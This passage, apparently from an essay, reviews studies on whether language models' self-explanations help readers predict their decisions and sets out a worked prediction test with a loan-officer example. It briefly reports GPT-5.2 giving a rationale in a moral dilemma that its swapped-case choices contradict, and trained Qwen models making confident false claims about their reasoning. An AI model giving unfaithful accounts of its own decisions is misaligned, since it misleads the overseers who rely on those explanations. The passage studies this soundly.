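Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, with other language models as the readers. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven collections, including medical records, employee records and moral dilemmas. Most of the cases came from real data, so the changes between them were realistic, and the cases in a pair generally differed in no more than two features. The researchers expressed the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

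normalized gain = (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain ranged from 11 to 37%, so the best rationales corrected about a third of the readers' mistakes. The gain was only 6% on the moral dilemmas. In one of these, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or swerve into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Across the models, roughly 5 to 15% of rationales led every reader to the wrong prediction.

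Part of this gain may come from reading any sensible explanation of the decision. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each rationale with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own rationales did better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The replacements provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what readers learned required no privileged access. The same check would work for human experts. If a colleague's reasons for refusing a loan help readers predict a loan officer's decisions as well as the officer's own reasons do, the officer's reasons have added nothing specific to that officer.

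Other researchers have found smaller benefits or none. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of the five language models that read them. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The study suggests that its results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because it used different tasks.

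In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and had them predict its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that did not affect GPT-4's answer. An expert's explanation could easily mislead a trainee in the same way.

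The change in the volunteers' accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers had altered the original question to create the new one. Some new questions were so similar to the original that people could already predict the answer, so an explanation could not help much.

### A worked prediction test

A better test includes diagnostic cases, in which the stated reason and a rival cue point to different decisions. Suppose a loan officer claims to judge applications by repayment record, but a researcher suspects that the officer goes by how long applicants have lived at their address. The diagnostic cases would be applicants who do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

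1. The officer decides 100 new files. In 80 of them, the record and the address favor the same decision. In the other 20, they favor opposite decisions.
2. The researcher collects 20 of the officer's earlier decisions and asks for a rationale for each. The officer decides the new files first, so that giving reasons cannot change those decisions.
3. The researcher assigns readers at random to four groups, which see different amounts of this material, and asks them to predict the decisions on the new files.
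4. The researcher scores the diagnostic files separately.

| What the readers saw | Correct on all 100 files | Correct on the 80 ordinary files | Correct on the 20 diagnostic files |
|---|---|---|---|
| One past decision | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| The same decision with its rationale | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| Twenty past decisions | 78 | 64 | 14 |
| The same twenty with their rationales | 79 | 65 | 14 |

The rationale for a single decision raises the total from 60 to 75, a normalized gain of 15/40, or 37.5%. All of the gain comes from files on which the record and the address agree, so a reader who goes by the record will predict those correctly even if the officer looks only at the address. On the diagnostic files, readers do no better than chance, with or without the rationale.

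Readers who believed the rationale would get nearly all the diagnostic files right if the officer went by the record, and nearly all of them wrong if the officer went only by the address. A score of 10 could mean that the officer follows the record about half the time, or that the readers didn't consistently apply the rationale. The researcher can find out which by checking how often the officer and the readers each sided with the record.

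Readers who saw 20 past decisions without reasons did better on the diagnostic files, and adding the rationales raised their total by only one. In this example, a trainee trying to predict the officer's decisions would do better to study the officer's files than to ask for reasons. A faithful and useful rationale would have helped even readers who already had the past decisions.

The overall gain also depends on the mix of files. If half the new files were diagnostic and readers were equally accurate on each type, the normalized gain would fall from 37.5% to about 21%, even with the same rationale. Twenty diagnostic files are also too few for a real study, because a reader who guessed would get 14 or more right about 6% of the time. Adding readers would not fully solve this, since they would all judge the same 20 files.

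For a model, the procedure is the same except that the researcher puts each file into a new conversation and can run it several times to find the most common answer. Mayne and colleagues used repeated runs to estimate how much a model's randomness limited prediction. A reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have achieved a gain of only about 78%, compared with the 36% they measured. For an officer, the researcher would have to estimate this limit from a few disguised repeats.

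The test can still miss an unfaithful rationale if nobody thinks of the right rival cue. It can also fail a faithful one that readers find too technical to apply. It shows whether readers can predict the officer, not whether the officer is right. When the result is poor, the ways of finding out why are very different for an expert and a model:

| What researchers or employers can do | With a human expert | With a language model |
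|---|---|---|
| Rerun the decision | Only with a disguised case or after a long wait, because the expert may remember it | Hundreds of times in new conversations, with one cue changed |
| Open up the process | Record eye movements and information use, which show attention but not influence | Read and change internal states, if they have the weights, though they still have to test what each state does |
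| Retrain | Give feedback that may change later decisions, with no untouched copy of the expert for comparison | Train a copy to lose a fact or gain a preference, then compare it with the original |
| Question | Ask what the expert remembers, at the risk of suggesting the answer | Ask as often as they like, though the wording can change the answer and a new conversation holds no record of the decision |
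| Hold to account | Demand reasons, compare them with later decisions, and discipline or dismiss the expert | Correct or withdraw the model, and hold its developer or the organization using it responsible |
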